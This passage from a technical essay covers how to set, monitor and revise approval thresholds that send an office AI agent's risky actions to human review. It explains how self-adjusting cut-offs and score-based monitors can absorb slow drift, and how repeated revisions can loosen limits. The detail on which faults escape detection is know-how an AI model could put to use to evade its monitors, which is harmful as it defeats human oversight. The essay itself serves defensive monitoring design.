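The inquiry takes days, and the company has to decide how to run the gate in the meantime. Lowering the cut-off to 0.0101 immediately adds 100 approvals a day. In the earlier examples, a harmful action costs $400, which is 50 times the cost of a review, so a review costs $8 and the extra approvals cost $800 a day. If the odds have doubled, reviewers can prevent about three more harmful actions a day, avoiding $1,200 in harm. If the alarm is false, they prevent about 1.5, avoiding $600.

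Tightening therefore gains $400 a day after a real alarm and loses $200 a day after a false one. It pays on average if more than a third of alarms are real, and about 58% are at the rates assumed earlier. These dollar figures assume that reviewers catch every harmful action. If they catch only two thirds, tightening breaks even after a real doubling and still loses money after a false alarm, so it can't pay on average.

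Loosening a threshold should require stronger evidence than tightening it, partly because outcomes above the cut-off are incomplete. A mistaken loosening may also cause irreversible harm, whereas a mistaken tightening wastes reviewers' time only until the company reverses it. In addition, the people who propose a looser limit often gain from it. The company should therefore ask for new audits, collected after the proposal, and for approval from someone who is not responsible for the agent's output.

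*Assured Autonomy* (Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar order of responses for autonomous systems in general. A breach of a fixed threshold narrows the actions the system may take. If the breach persists, the system returns to a conservative policy, and if the risk stays high, a person must authorise each commitment. The paper advises designers to weigh missed detections, false alarms and delays against reviewers' workload when setting these thresholds.

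The asymmetry does more harm the longer the company takes to clear a false alarm. Five days of full review lead to 500 needless approvals, and two months lead to 6,000. The extra prompts may also make reviewers less attentive to the actions that were already on hold. If the company tightens the gate after every alarm and never loosens it, false alarms alone will eventually send almost every action to a person.

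Returning to an approved cut-off after a false alarm should therefore be easier than adopting a looser one for the first time. If the fresh audits match the reference, the company has the same evidence for the old cut-off as before, and it needs new evidence only for a looser one.

### A precedent from banking

Bank regulators have tied counted failures to fixed responses since the 1990s. Each day a bank's model estimates a loss that the bank should exceed on only 1% of days. A day with a larger loss is an exception, so an accurate model should produce about 2.5 exceptions in 250 trading days, roughly a year. The bank must hold capital in proportion to its estimated risk, and under the 1996 rules the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision set the multiplier at 3 plus an amount that depends on the exceptions:

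| Zone | Exceptions in 250 days | Added to the multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Green | 0–4 | 0 |
| Yellow | 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 0.40, 0.50, 0.65, 0.75, 0.85 |
| Red | 10 or more | 1.00 |

The committee chose the increases to restore the intended standard, much as a lower cut-off restores the tolerated risk. Five exceptions in 250 days suggest that the model covers only 98% of days. If results are normally distributed, the loss at the 99% level is about 1.14 times the loss at the 98% level, so the multiplier must rise by about 14%, or 0.40.

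It used three zones because no single limit gave acceptable error rates. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* gives these figures:

| Exceptions needed to reject a model | Accurate models rejected | Models with 98% coverage accepted | Models with 97% coverage accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10.8% | 43.9% | 12.8% |
| 7 | 1.4% | 76.4% | 37.5% |
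| 10 | under 0.1% | 97.0% | 77.9% |

Under the 1996 text, the default in the yellow zone is to raise the capital requirement unless the bank shows that its model is sound. Supervisors can consider the cause. A faulty calculation should lead to an increase, while sudden market volatility may not mean that the model needs a redesign. In the red zone the increase is automatic, apart from the narrow case where a major market shift causes many exceptions at once.

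The current rules, in the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Internal models approach*, keep the same zones but call the middle one amber. The multiplier now runs from 1.50 to 2.00, so the largest increase is still a third. A day with missing data counts as an exception, so a bank gains nothing by losing records. The office company could likewise count an unfinished audit as harmful.

These rules also make it harder to regain permission to use a model than to lose it. A separate test compares the daily profits and losses from a trading desk's own model with the desk's. If they differ too much, the desk enters the red zone and must stop using the model. It can resume only after it reaches the green zone and has met the limits on exceptions over the past 12 months.

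The office company could apply the committee's definitions to each month's audits. With 15 harmful actions predicted in 3,000 audits, the yellow zone would start at 22 harmful actions and the red zone at 31. An unchanged agent would leave the green zone in about 5% of months. If harmful actions became twice as common, it would leave the green zone in about 95% of months and reach the red zone in about 45%. The company could decide beforehand to lower the cut-off to 0.0101 after a yellow result, unless the inquiry finds a fault in the labels, and to also return the agent to its last approved version after a red result.

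## Thresholds that adjust themselves and the drift they hide

The company could let software move the cut-off a little after every action instead of waiting for an alarm and an inquiry. The cut-off would then follow drift within hours. These rules have an unusually strong mathematical guarantee, but that guarantee can hold while the agent becomes much more dangerous.

### The update rule and its proof

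Suppose the company has enough reviewers to check one in ten of the actions its agent proposes. It could use the online quantile tracker, which Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani (2023), in *Conformal PID Control for Time Series Prediction*, describe. Let q be the cut-off, and let e be 1 if an action scores above it and 0 if not. After each action,

new q = q + η(e − α),

where α is the target share of held actions and η is the step size. Each score above the cut-off counts as an alarm, and unlike an alarm on a control chart, it changes the threshold itself. With a target of 10%, an alarm raises the cut-off by 0.9η and a quiet step lowers it by 0.1η, so nine quiet steps cancel one alarm.

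To prove that the alarm rate stays on target, add up the updates over T steps. The intermediate cut-offs cancel, which leaves

average of e − α = (final q − first q)/(ηT).

If scores lie between 0 and 1, the cut-off can't move far outside that range. It falls whenever it is above 1, because no score triggers an alarm, and rises whenever it is below 0, because every score does. With η at 0.05, the alarm rate after T actions is therefore within 21/T of the target, or 0.21 percentage points after 10,000 actions. This bound doesn't depend on where the scores come from, so it holds even if an adversary picks them.

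*Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) introduced this approach for prediction ranges that should contain the true value 90% of the time. The method widens the next range after a miss and narrows it after a hit. In tests on stock-market volatility, ranges with a fixed confidence level failed for the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 crisis. The adaptive ranges missed about as often as a random sequence with a 10% miss rate would. In a replay of the 2020 US election, with about 3,000 counties reporting from east to west, the fixed ranges fell well short of 90% when reporting moved into a new time zone, while the adaptive ranges stayed close to 90%.

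The guarantee is weaker over short periods. With the step size that Gibbs and Candès used, the miss rate after 1,000 predictions could still be 18 percentage points off target. Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani therefore add a second model that anticipates errors. During one ten-week period of the pandemic in California, the official US forecast's 80% ranges missed the death count eight times, compared with three times for the corrected ranges.

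### Following scores or following harm

Gibbs and Candès count an error when a prediction turns out to be wrong, but the office tracker counts an alarm when a score is high. Because the tracker never uses the outcome, it can move the threshold in the wrong direction.

Suppose the odds of harm double for every action and the model's scores rise to match, each by 0.69 in log-odds. More scores then exceed the cut-off, so the tracker raises it until the gate again holds one action in ten. A cut-off that started at 0.02 ends near 0.039, although the company tolerates a risk of only 2%.

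The company could instead adjust the cut-off using audited outcomes. To keep the harm rate among unreviewed actions at 0.5%, it would lower the cut-off after each harmful action and raise it 1/199 as far after each harmless one. The same cancellation keeps the long-run harm rate near the target, provided that the scores still separate risky actions from safe ones and a stricter cut-off reduces harm. But the guarantee covers only the average, so months without harm can offset a burst of harmful actions. The rule also loosens the cut-off after every harmless audit, without anyone deciding that it should.

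Gibbs and Candès assume that the true outcome is known after every step, which is rarely the case for an agent. *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (2024) extends the tracker to labels that arrive only some of the time. In *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback*, Skalse, Pona and colleagues (2026) consider a harder case, with safety monitoring of language models as an example. The system either decides by itself and never learns the outcome, or asks for the label and makes no decision. Over T cases, their method asks at random in a fraction T^(−1/3) of them, which is 1% when T is a million. Its expected shortfall from the target shrinks at the same rate. They also prove that a smarter rule for when to ask can't improve this worst-case guarantee.

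### How little evidence a change leaves

In *The Price of Self-Calibration*, Atarmla (2026) calculates how much evidence of a fault a score-based tracker gives. Atarmla treats a fault as something that adds to the scores, such as a failing sensor or an agent that takes riskier actions.

Suppose two trackers receive the same random scores, except that one tracker's scores are all δ higher after a lasting jump. That tracker's cut-off rises until it is about δ above the other's. Each extra alarm adds η to the gap between them, so the jump causes about δ/η extra alarms in total. The exact number is always within one alarm of δ/η, however long the fault lasts.

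If a fault raises the scores by a further c at every step, the tracker never fully catches up. To keep pace, the cut-off has to rise by c per step on average. Its average rise is η times the excess of the alarm rate above α, so the alarm rate settles at α + c/η, regardless of how large the fault eventually becomes.

Atarmla simulated the rule with a target of 0.1, a step size of 0.05 and normally distributed scores with a standard deviation of 1:

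| Change in the scores | Predicted | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Jump of 1 | 20 extra alarms | 20 in each of 50 runs |
| Jump of 3 | 60 extra alarms | 60 in each of 50 runs |
| Ramp of 0.001 per step | Alarm rate of 0.12 | 0.1200 |
| Ramp of 0.008 per step | Alarm rate of 0.26 | 0.2600 |

The cut-off can rise by at most 0.045 per step at these settings, so if scores climb at least that fast, nearly every score eventually triggers an alarm. Slower ramps are easy to miss. In one run, a jump of four standard deviations briefly raised the alarm rate to 0.26, while a ramp that reached eight standard deviations never raised it above 0.14.

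If the office agent's tracker uses the log-odds of the scores, with the same settings, a doubling of the odds causes about 14 extra held actions in total. If the log-odds have a standard deviation of about 1, the tracker adjusts within a few hundred actions, less than a day's work. If the doubling takes a year, the same 14 extra actions are spread among about 40,000 held ones. If the scoring model does not detect the change, there are no extra held actions.

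A steady alarm rate is no evidence that the agent is safe, because a gate that held every tenth action regardless of score would also meet the 10% target exactly.

### Reading the alarm rate correctly

The alarm rate contains some information about drift, but analysts will miss most of it if they use ordinary statistics that treat alarms as independent. Under that assumption, the number of held actions in a year would have a standard deviation of about 190, and 14 extra would be impossible to notice. But each alarm raises the tracker's cut-off and makes the next alarm less likely, so alarms are far more regular and the standard deviation is only about 3 by Atarmla's formula.

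When the updates are summed over a window of L steps, the intermediate cut-offs cancel, so the alarm rate differs from its target by exactly the change in the cut-off divided by ηL. The cut-off stays within a narrow band when nothing has changed, so for long windows the random error in the alarm rate shrinks in proportion to 1/L instead of the usual 1/√L.

Atarmla compared two detectors that checked the alarm rate over windows of 800 steps, one with limits from the ordinary formula and the other with limits from the correct one. Neither gave a false alarm in 40 runs. When a ramp raised the alarm rate from 0.100 to 0.116, the ordinary detector caught the rise in 12% of runs and the correct one caught it in all runs. Halving the speed of a fault quadruples the window needed to detect it with the ordinary formula, but only doubles the window with the correct one.

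The company can get the same information by plotting the cut-off. After the scores jump by 1, the alarm rate returns to 10%, but the cut-off stays about 1 higher, a rise of nearly nine times its usual standard deviation. The plot can't show whether the scores rose because the agent became more dangerous or because something harmless changed.

### Faults that no score monitor can detect

Atarmla proves that this ambiguity limits every monitor that uses only scores. Suppose harmless changes can move the scores by up to v per step, and the monitor must keep its false-alarm probability at or below 5% for all such changes. Then any fault that moves the scores by up to 2v per step can go undetected, however large it grows.

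To prove this, suppose the fault adds θ to the scores while a harmless drift adds −θ/2. Their sum is θ/2, which changes by at most v per step, so the monitor receives the same data as it would under a drift it has to tolerate. It can therefore raise an alarm with a probability of at most 5%.

The argument applies to any decision rule over any length of time, including betting methods that stay valid under continuous checking. A fault no faster than v is hidden even when nothing else changes. A fault between v and 2v stays hidden only if a harmless drift in the opposite direction offsets part of it. Suppose the company accepts that changes in its work may shift the log-odds of the scores by up to 0.05 a month. The agent's mistakes could then add 0.1 a month while the work becomes safer by 0.05. The scores would rise at the permitted speed, and the fault would double the odds of harm in seven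 months.

The company may set this tolerance unintentionally. In Atarmla's simulation, the tracker's alarm rate stays within one percentage point of its target when drift is at most 0.0005 per step. If the company treats any alarm rate in that range as normal, and requires later checks to do the same, it accepts that faults of up to 0.001 per step may go undetected. At 0.001 per step, a fault reaches ten standard deviations in 10,000 steps. A smaller η narrows the range of faults that can go undetected, but the tracker recovers more slowly from legitimate changes.

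The theorem describes the worst case, and a monitor might still detect many faults if harmless drift rarely disguises them. The formulas are exact only for this update rule and a single-number score, and the alarm counts also assume independent noise. The experiments simulate the rule itself, so they confirm the mathematics but don't show how often real faults are slow enough to escape detection. Most importantly for the office, Atarmla assumes that nobody learns which alarms were right, and leaves the case where true labels are occasionally available to later work.

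Atarmla also cites Hong (2026), *The Boiling Frog Threshold*, as an example of faults absorbed in this way, but the detectors in that experiment did not adapt to the drift. They compared new errors with a fixed baseline from before it began. Hong gradually corrupted what simulated robots sensed and found that below a sharp limit on drift speed, the detectors almost never raised an alarm. The drift lasted at most 700 steps, so a slow fault might have shown up later. In one unstable robot, moderate drift caused a fall after about 25 steps, but the detectors needed about 50 to raise an alarm, so the fixed baseline did not allow a warning before the fall.

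### Keeping the reference frozen

A monitor that keeps adding new observations to its reference data also adapts, and its evidence fades after a change, as PITMonitor's does. The method in *Testing For Distribution Shifts with Conditional Conformal Test Martingales* (Shaer, Bar and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by ranking each new score only against a fixed reference set.

A fixed reference set represents normal behaviour imperfectly, and comparing thousands of scores with it repeats the same error each time. Shaer and colleagues deduct an allowance for this error from every bet. At 95% confidence, a simple version of the allowance is about 2.5 percentage points for 3,000 reference scores, so the average rank must move by more than that before evidence builds up. Because scores need no audits, the office could use all 90,000 from a 90-day reference period, which would reduce the allowance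 to about half a percentage point. *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (2026) handles the repeated comparisons differently, but it also proves that a reference set of fixed size limits the power of every detector that assumes nothing about the distribution.

Changes that come late also take longer to detect. In *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026) found that Shaer's method took about nine times as long to detect a change when 4,000 ordinary scores came before it. Their own version starts a new bet at every step and detected changes two to five times faster after 4,000 to 8,000 ordinary scores. Its delay grows only with the logarithm of the time before the change. They prove that no monitor that limits its chance of ever giving a false alarm can do fundamentally better.

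All of these methods monitor scores, so the company still needs outcome labels to tell harmful changes from harmless ones.

### Pairing an adaptive cut-off with a frozen monitor

Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, explain how a label-based tracker differs from a test. Both add up the differences between observed and permitted loss. The test raises an alarm when this evidence is strong enough, while the tracker uses it to move the threshold and never raises an alarm. The company can use the same labels for both. The test stays valid while the threshold moves, because the gate sets each threshold before the outcome used to test it is known.

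Timans and colleagues run a separate bet for each candidate threshold and reject a threshold once there is strong evidence that it breaks the limit. If they reject every threshold, the model itself needs updating. The guarantee on false alarms applies to each threshold separately, so it doesn't cover a company that keeps switching to whichever remaining threshold looks best.

The office company needs two frozen comparisons, because each can miss a change that the other detects. One is the CUSUM, which compares outcomes with the scores from the approved scoring model. The other is a bet against the claim that at most 0.5% of unreviewed actions do harm. After the odds of harm double, the results depend on what moves the cut-off:

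| | Cut-off follows the scores | Cut-off follows audited harm |
|---|---|---|
| Scores rise with the odds | Cut-off rises to about 0.039 and harm doubles; only the bet raises an alarm | Cut-off falls until harm is back at 0.5%; neither raises an alarm, but approvals increase |
| Scores stay the same | Cut-off stays at 0.02 and harm doubles; both raise an alarm | Cut-off falls until harm is back at 0.5%; only the CUSUM raises an alarm |

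In the upper-left case the scores are still correct, so the CUSUM has nothing to detect.

A frozen limit also makes slow change detectable. If the harm rate doubles steadily over a year, the bet starts to gain on average after about five months, when the rate passes 0.72%. A score-following tracker would hold only 14 extra actions over the year. Five months is a long time, so the company should also compare the current cut-off with the approved one every week. This check needs no labels.

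*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) combines adaptation and detection in one system. One monitor tracks only the inputs. When it detects a change, the system gives more weight to past cases that resemble the new ones. A second monitor, which uses labels, raises an alarm if outcomes still don't fit after this adjustment. In simulated data for a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, a shift towards younger patients, whom the model already handled well, caused no alarm. Alarms followed a shift towards much older patients than the model had seen and the arrival of a new strain that was especially severe in children. With the new strain, the mix of patients hadn't changed, so the system could attribute the alarm to a changed relation between age and illness.

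Self-adjustment is safest when it can only make the gate stricter than the approved setting. The office company could let the cut-off move freely below 0.02 but never above it, and let only people change that cap. If the odds of harm doubled and the scores reflected it, the cut-off couldn't rise to hide the change. The share of held actions would jump from 10% to about 28%, or from roughly 110 a day to 310, and stay there. The change would be obvious, though reviewers would be overloaded until the company found the cause.

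Without a cap, a self-adjusting cut-off is acceptable only for harms that are frequent, reversible and quickly labelled, such as meeting invitations sent to the wrong colleague. Self-adjusting cut-offs can also be used to choose which low-risk actions get an extra check, because a mistake there wastes some audit time but doesn't let a riskier action run.

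## Keeping repeated revisions from adding up to a looser limit

Letting only people raise the cap on a cut-off stops software from loosening the gate by itself, but people can still loosen it gradually through revisions that each look harmless and pass a test.

### How small revisions add up

Suppose the office company compares each new version of its agent with the previous one, and approves the new version if the harm rate among unreviewed actions has risen by at most 0.1 percentage points. If ten revisions in a row each raise the rate by the full 0.1 points, it goes from 0.5% to 1.5%, or from five harmful actions a day to fifteen, even though every revision passed its test.

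A strict test slows this down, because it approves a version only if the data rule out a rise in the harm rate larger than the margin. But a small margin requires many audits. To have an 80% chance of approving an equally safe version, with a margin of 0.1 points and a 5% error level, the company would need about 62,000 audits of each version, or 20 months of audits at 100 a day. With a margin of 0.5 points, about 2,500 would be enough. But that margin would allow a single revision to double the harm rate, and a version that raised the rate by 0.25 points would still pass about 30% of the time.

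The risk of a wrong approval also grows with each revision. Suppose each test has a 5% chance of approving a revision that breaks its margin. If the company proposes ten such revisions and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is about 40%. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (Dubey and Huo, 2026) makes the same calculation for question-answering services that operators keep upgrading. Its certificates are statistical upper bounds on the error rate of one configuration. If 100 independent certificates each have a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong is 99.4%. Splitting the 5% among the certificates lowers that chance to about 4.9%.

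The two problems make each other worse when the company compares each new version only with the last one, because a version approved by mistake becomes the standard for the next.

### Bio-creep in medicine

Medical researchers have worried about this for more than twenty years. A non-inferiority trial tests whether a new treatment is at most slightly worse than the standard one. Doctors may accept a small loss of effect in return for fewer side effects or simpler treatment. Investigators set the largest acceptable loss, called the margin, in advance. If treatment B is slightly worse than A but passes the trial, it may become the standard for testing C. Treatments can gradually become less effective over a series of such trials, which is called bio-creep.

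*Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation* (Gladstone and Vach, 2014) reports that D'Agostino and colleagues raised the concern about degradation in 2003. Members of the US Congress were later worried enough to prompt an official review of how the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) used non-inferiority trials.

Gladstone and Vach collected 174 trials and estimated how well their margins protected patients. Their middle scenario assumes that 69% of the treatments entering such trials are worse than the standard. They simulated each trial 10,000 times and calculated what share of the treatments that passed were worse. The median across trials was 56%, so the trials filtered out some inferior treatments, but often more than half of those that passed were still worse. This result depends on the assumed 69%, and treatments count as worse even if the loss is tiny.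 The simulations cover single trials, so they are evidence that the first step of bio-creep is likely, but not that long chains of decline have occurred.

*Non-efficacy benefits and non-inferiority margins* (2021), a review of heart trials, warns that such chains could form with coronary stents and artificial valves if manufacturers test each generation only against the previous one. Some of these trials had margins that allowed the new device to carry more than 1.5 times the risk of the old one.

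Poorly run comparisons speed up the decline. *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* (2020) reports that if 10% of participants switch to the other treatment, the chance of wrongly accepting an inferior one can rise from 2.5% to between 8% and 10%. Switching makes the two groups more alike, which hides the difference between the treatments. Logging some of the old version's actions as the new version's would have the same effect.

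### Approval policies for medical software

In 2019 the FDA proposed letting companies update approved medical algorithms without a new review each time if they followed a protocol agreed in advance. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, asked what such a protocol should require.

Feng and colleagues judged algorithms on sensitivity, the share of ill patients correctly identified, and specificity, the share of healthy patients correctly cleared. A modification is acceptable relative to an earlier version if it is better on at least one measure and worse on the other by no more than a set margin. An approval is bad if the new version is unacceptable relative to even one previously approved version. They designed two policies to limit bad approvals.

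The first policy limits the Bad Approval Count (BAC), the expected number of bad approvals within a moving window of time. It tests each candidate against every approved version, from oldest to newest, and stops at the first failure. A bad candidate can get through only by wrongly passing the test against the first version it is unacceptable to, so running the whole sequence doesn't raise the error probability. Each candidate uses up part of a fixed error allowance, and the company gets that part back when the test leaves the window.

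The second policy limits the Bad Approval and Benchmark Ratios (BABR). An approved version becomes a benchmark if tests show it is better than the previous benchmark on at least one measure and no worse on the other. The policy limits the expected number of bad approvals divided by one plus the expected number of new benchmarks, and it applies a similar limit to benchmarks accepted by mistake. A company that proves an improvement can therefore test more candidates. Feng and colleagues divide by benchmarks rather than approvals because a company could inflate the number of approvals by switching back and forth between two nearly equal versions.

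They compared these policies with two simpler rules in simulations with a margin of five percentage points. In one simulation, each proposal was 2.5 points worse than the current version on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other. The weaker measure alternated, so both declined over time. In another, proposals improved at first and then alternated between getting worse and getting better. These were the final specificities, averaged over 50 runs:

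| Approval rule | Steady decline, from 0.787 | Rises and falls, from 0.697 |
|---|---|---|
| Compare with the last approved version only | 0.719 | 0.801 |
| Compare with the original only | 0.778 | 0.749 |
| BAC policy | 0.781 | 0.799 |
| BABR policy | 0.782 | 0.799 |

Sensitivity followed almost the same pattern. Comparing only with the last version lowered each measure by about seven points when proposals got steadily worse. Comparing only with the original worked in that case but did badly when quality rose and fell, because once the algorithm had improved well beyond the original, a version much worse than the current one could still pass.

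The stricter policies delay good changes. When every proposal was four points better than the current version, specificity over the whole run averaged 0.753 under the BAC policy and 0.770 under the rule that used only the last version. The policies also rely on a fairly stable ranking of versions. In a simulation where the better version kept changing, the BAC policy averaged 0.687, lower than the 0.711 for never approving anything.

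### Comparing with the original reference

The office company should compare every revision with the reference that people approved, no matter how many revisions have been made since. With a reference rate of 0.5% and a margin of 0.1 points, the harm rate can't exceed 0.6% unless a test gives a wrong result. In the earlier example of ten revisions, the second would exceed this limit.

*A victim of its own progress* (2026) similarly recommends basing margins for migraine drugs at least partly on the original placebo trials. If drug B is compared only with A, and C only with B, nobody checks how much of A's original advantage over a placebo is left.

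AI agents can now propose changes to their own prompts, memories, tools and workflows, so a company may face many more revisions than its staff would write. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) requires a candidate to beat the current version by a meaningful amount on at least one goal, and compares it with a fixed reference on every ability that it must not damage. A candidate for the office agent might have to save more approvals than the current version while staying within 0.1 points of the original harm rate.

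Comparing new versions only with the original still allows safety to worsen after it has improved. If the harm rate falls to 0.2%, a later version at 0.5% would still meet the approved limit, even though it more than doubles the rate clients have become used to. The company can prevent this by also comparing candidates with the safest version so far, as the BAC policy does.

The company can also avoid some chains of revisions by testing several cut-offs together against the same reference, instead of raising the cut-off a little every quarter. Researchers who want to shorten a course of treatment face a similar choice. They could run one trial after another, each with a shorter control course. *The DURATIONS randomised trial design* instead proposes testing all the lengths in one trial, which avoids this source of bio-creep.

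### Fixing the margin and the benefit in advance

If the company chooses the margin after seeing the results, it can always find one that the new version passes. Suppose the audits are consistent with a rise in the harm rate of up to 0.3 points. Someone who wants the new version could then argue that 0.3 points was always a reasonable margin. Lonkar therefore requires the company to fix all measures, margins and comparison versions before it sees any audit results.

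The company should also state in advance what it will gain from the extra risk, and then measure it. The heart-trial review found many trials in which the new device had no clear advantage to justify a loss of effectiveness. One example is dissolving stents, which designers expected to need a shorter course of anti-clotting drugs and to cause fewer late clots. Later evidence showed that such benefits may be absent, or that the new device may do worse. If the office company accepts more risk to save 100 approvals a day, it should check that daily approvals fall by 100.

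These rules can't stop a company from rewriting the limit itself, as some AI developers have done with their safety commitments.

### Fresh data for each attempt

Suppose the company tries 20 versions of a prompt, audits 1,000 actions for each, and picks the version with the fewest harmful actions. Even if every version has a true harm rate of 0.5%, there is a 56% chance that the winner's audit finds at most one harmful action, an apparent rate of 0.1% or less. The company therefore can't use the same audits to prove that the winner is safer. It has to freeze that version and audit it again.

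Dubey and Huo's rule is to choose the next configuration before collecting the data that will certify it. They tested the rule on a service that returns a set of possible answers. The target was a miss rate of at most 10%, where a miss is a set that omits the correct answer. After a switch to a weaker model, the miss rate was 8.9% with fresh calibration and 15.4% with calibration on the old model's scores. However, with only 100 fresh questions and a 1.25% chance of error, their method can certify only that the miss rate is at most 17.5%, which is well above the target.

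The labels need the same care when a language model judges the outcomes, because a new version may write in a style that the judge scores higher without doing the task better. Lonkar's method compares the judge with a more trusted procedure on a separate sample for each candidate, and subtracts an upper estimate of how much the judge overrates it. Lonkar tested this on simulated scores, with 3,000 series of ten candidates for each setting. When the judge overrated candidates by 0.25 points on a scale from 0 to 1, a test without the correction accepted at least one harmful candidate in 2,997 of the 3,000 series. The corrected test accepted no harmful candidates, but with 5,000 cases in each sample, it approved only 66% of the good ones.

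The correction also depends on a representative sample. In another simulation, the separate sample showed a bias of 0.05 when the real bias was 0.25, and the corrected test accepted a harmful candidate in all 3,000 series. This could happen with an office agent if the trusted reviewers checked mainly simple emails but the judge was most lenient with contracts.

### When old data can be reused

Fresh audits are expensive, so the company will want to reuse old ones where it can. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Conformal Calibration under Recursive Selection*, study a related problem in which each case has to meet several requirements in turn, and analysts set each threshold from the cases that met the earlier requirements.

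If the scoring rules stay fixed, analysts can use one set of cases for all the thresholds, but they must drop the case whose score set the previous threshold. If they keep it, the result is slightly off. In one example with 40 cases, a new case should have at least a 25% chance of meeting two requirements, but the actual chance is 10/41, or 24.4%.

Reuse can cost much more if analysts refit the scoring rule to the old cases. The new rule can give unusually low scores to cases it has already seen, so their scores may reveal nothing about how it will score a new one. Suppose analysts have u old cases and f fresh ones, and set the threshold at the r-th lowest score. In the worst case, the chance that a new case scores at or below the threshold is only

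(r − u)/(f + 1),

or zero if r is less than u.

With 99 fresh cases, setting the threshold at the 90th-lowest score would guarantee 90%. If 50 of the 99 are old, the guarantee falls to 40/50, or 80%. If all 99 are old, only an infinite threshold is certain to be valid, and that threshold is useless because every case passes.

Yang and colleagues suggest a compromise, using one fresh set for several thresholds until someone refits the scores. Their theory covers successive requirements on the same case, so it proves nothing directly about revisions made months apart, but the reason for the failure is the same in both cases. The office company can test several cut-offs on one set of audits, in an order chosen beforehand, while its scoring model stays frozen. Once it retrains the model on those audits, it needs new ones for further tests.

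Using a fresh set of data for every step leaves less data for each one. When Yang and colleagues divided 300 cases among ten steps, at least one threshold was infinite in about two thirds of the runs. The company is therefore better off with a few well-tested revisions than with many small ones.

### A revision budget

Fresh data make each test valid by itself, but the errors of many tests still add up. A revision budget sets one total error probability, δ, for all the revisions the company will ever attempt. If the company knows that it will make at most ten attempts, it can give each of them δ/10. If it can't set a maximum, Dubey and Huo suggest giving attempt number r a share of

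6δ/(π²r²).

Podkopaev and Ramdas tried this schedule for repeated checks of a log. Its shares never add up to more than δ. The first attempt gets 61% of δ, and the first ten together get 94%.

The smaller a share is, the more evidence the company needs. The last column below shows how many actions near the cut-off reviewers would have to audit, without finding a harmful one, to establish that fewer than 2% of such actions do harm.

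| Attempt | Permitted chance of error | Harmless audits needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.030 | 173 |
| 2 | 0.0076 | 242 |
| 3 | 0.0034 | 282 |
| 10 | 0.0003 | 401 |
| 100 | 0.000003 | 629 |

The hundredth attempt has one ten-thousandth of the first attempt's share but needs fewer than four times as many audits, because the number of audits grows only logarithmically as the share shrinks. Splitting the total equally among ten attempts would require 263 audits for each, more than the schedule requires for the first two attempts but fewer than it requires from the third onwards. Real tests take longer than these minimums. If actions near the cut-off do harm 1% of the time, there is only an 18% chance that 173 audits in a row will find no harm, so the company needs to plan for a few that do.

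Lonkar applies the same kind of schedule to agents' own updates, but with far larger samples. In one example, each test needs about 85,000 cases at the first attempt, 158,000 at the tenth and 232,000 at the hundredth. Lonkar's formulas assume only that scores lie within a known range, and about 80% of the cases go to measuring the judge's bias. For harms with a yes-or-no label and trusted reviewers, a binomial test like the one in the table needs far fewer cases.

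The company has to count every attempt against the budget, including those it abandons. If it could drop an unpromising test and start again with the full 5%, an unsafe revision would have a 64% chance of passing at least once in 20 tries. Dubey and Huo therefore count every certificate the operator computes, even one it never uses. In Lonkar's system, a central controller numbers all the tests, and the numbering doesn't restart after a rejection, a rollback or a change of strategy. A revision that only tightens the gate normally needs no share of the budget, because a mistake there wastes reviewers' time but doesn't loosen the limit.

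A permanent budget makes approvals slower as the attempts add up. Feng and colleagues avoid this by returning each share to the budget after a time, but their limit then covers only the current window, and bad approvals can accumulate over many windows. They acknowledge that neither of their two policies can limit errors forever without giving up much of the benefit of updates. They suggest having experts do a full review every couple of years while an automatic policy handles changes in between.

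Continuous monitoring adds protection if an unsafe revision passes its test. Dubey and Huo run a single bet against the claim that errors stay within the certified limits, and they never reset it when the configuration changes. In replays of a model's answers, the bet raised an alarm within 5,000 questions in all 210 runs with a harmful change, and in none of the 222 runs with a harmless change or no change. The office company could run one bet, across all versions, against the claim that its harm rate stays within a fixed limit. Restarting the bet after each release would discard early evidence of a slow decline.

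### Letting software only tighten

Some designers go further and forbid software to loosen a limit at all. In *Governing What You Cannot Observe* (Marín and Chaudhary, 2026), an automatic controller may keep an agent's thresholds, tighten them or stop the agent. Only people can approve loosening a threshold.

They argue that if software can loosen a threshold in response to good results, an attacker can produce good results until it does. Loosening also makes the system look safer, because their controller measures safety by the distance to the threshold. Suppose a drift measure is at 0.06 and the threshold is 0.08, which leaves 25% of the permitted range unused. Raising the threshold to 0.12 increases the unused share to 50%, although the agent's behavior hasn't changed.

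The main objection to such a system is that it can block too much. Suppose the office software halves the cut-off after every alarm. Two false alarms would lower the cut-off to 0.005, and the gate would hold about 340 more actions a day. With ten separate charts that each give a false alarm every 1,000 days, two false alarms would take about 200 days. Marín and Chaudhary acknowledge that their controller cannot correct excessive restriction by itself.

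They reply that people can reset the threshold. Blocking a legitimate action is disruptive, but a person can review it and let it run, whereas stolen data or a completed fraud may be impossible to undo. This is a strong reason for the rule where harm is irreversible, but a weaker one for wrongly addressed meeting invitations, which the company can correct. The argument also leaves out how hundreds of extra prompts affect reviewers' attention.

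Frequent resets can also loosen the limit gradually. If managers raise the cut-off every few months to clear the queue, they may stop asking whether it should return to exactly where it was. Any setting looser than the last approved one should therefore count as a new revision, with new audits and a share of the budget.

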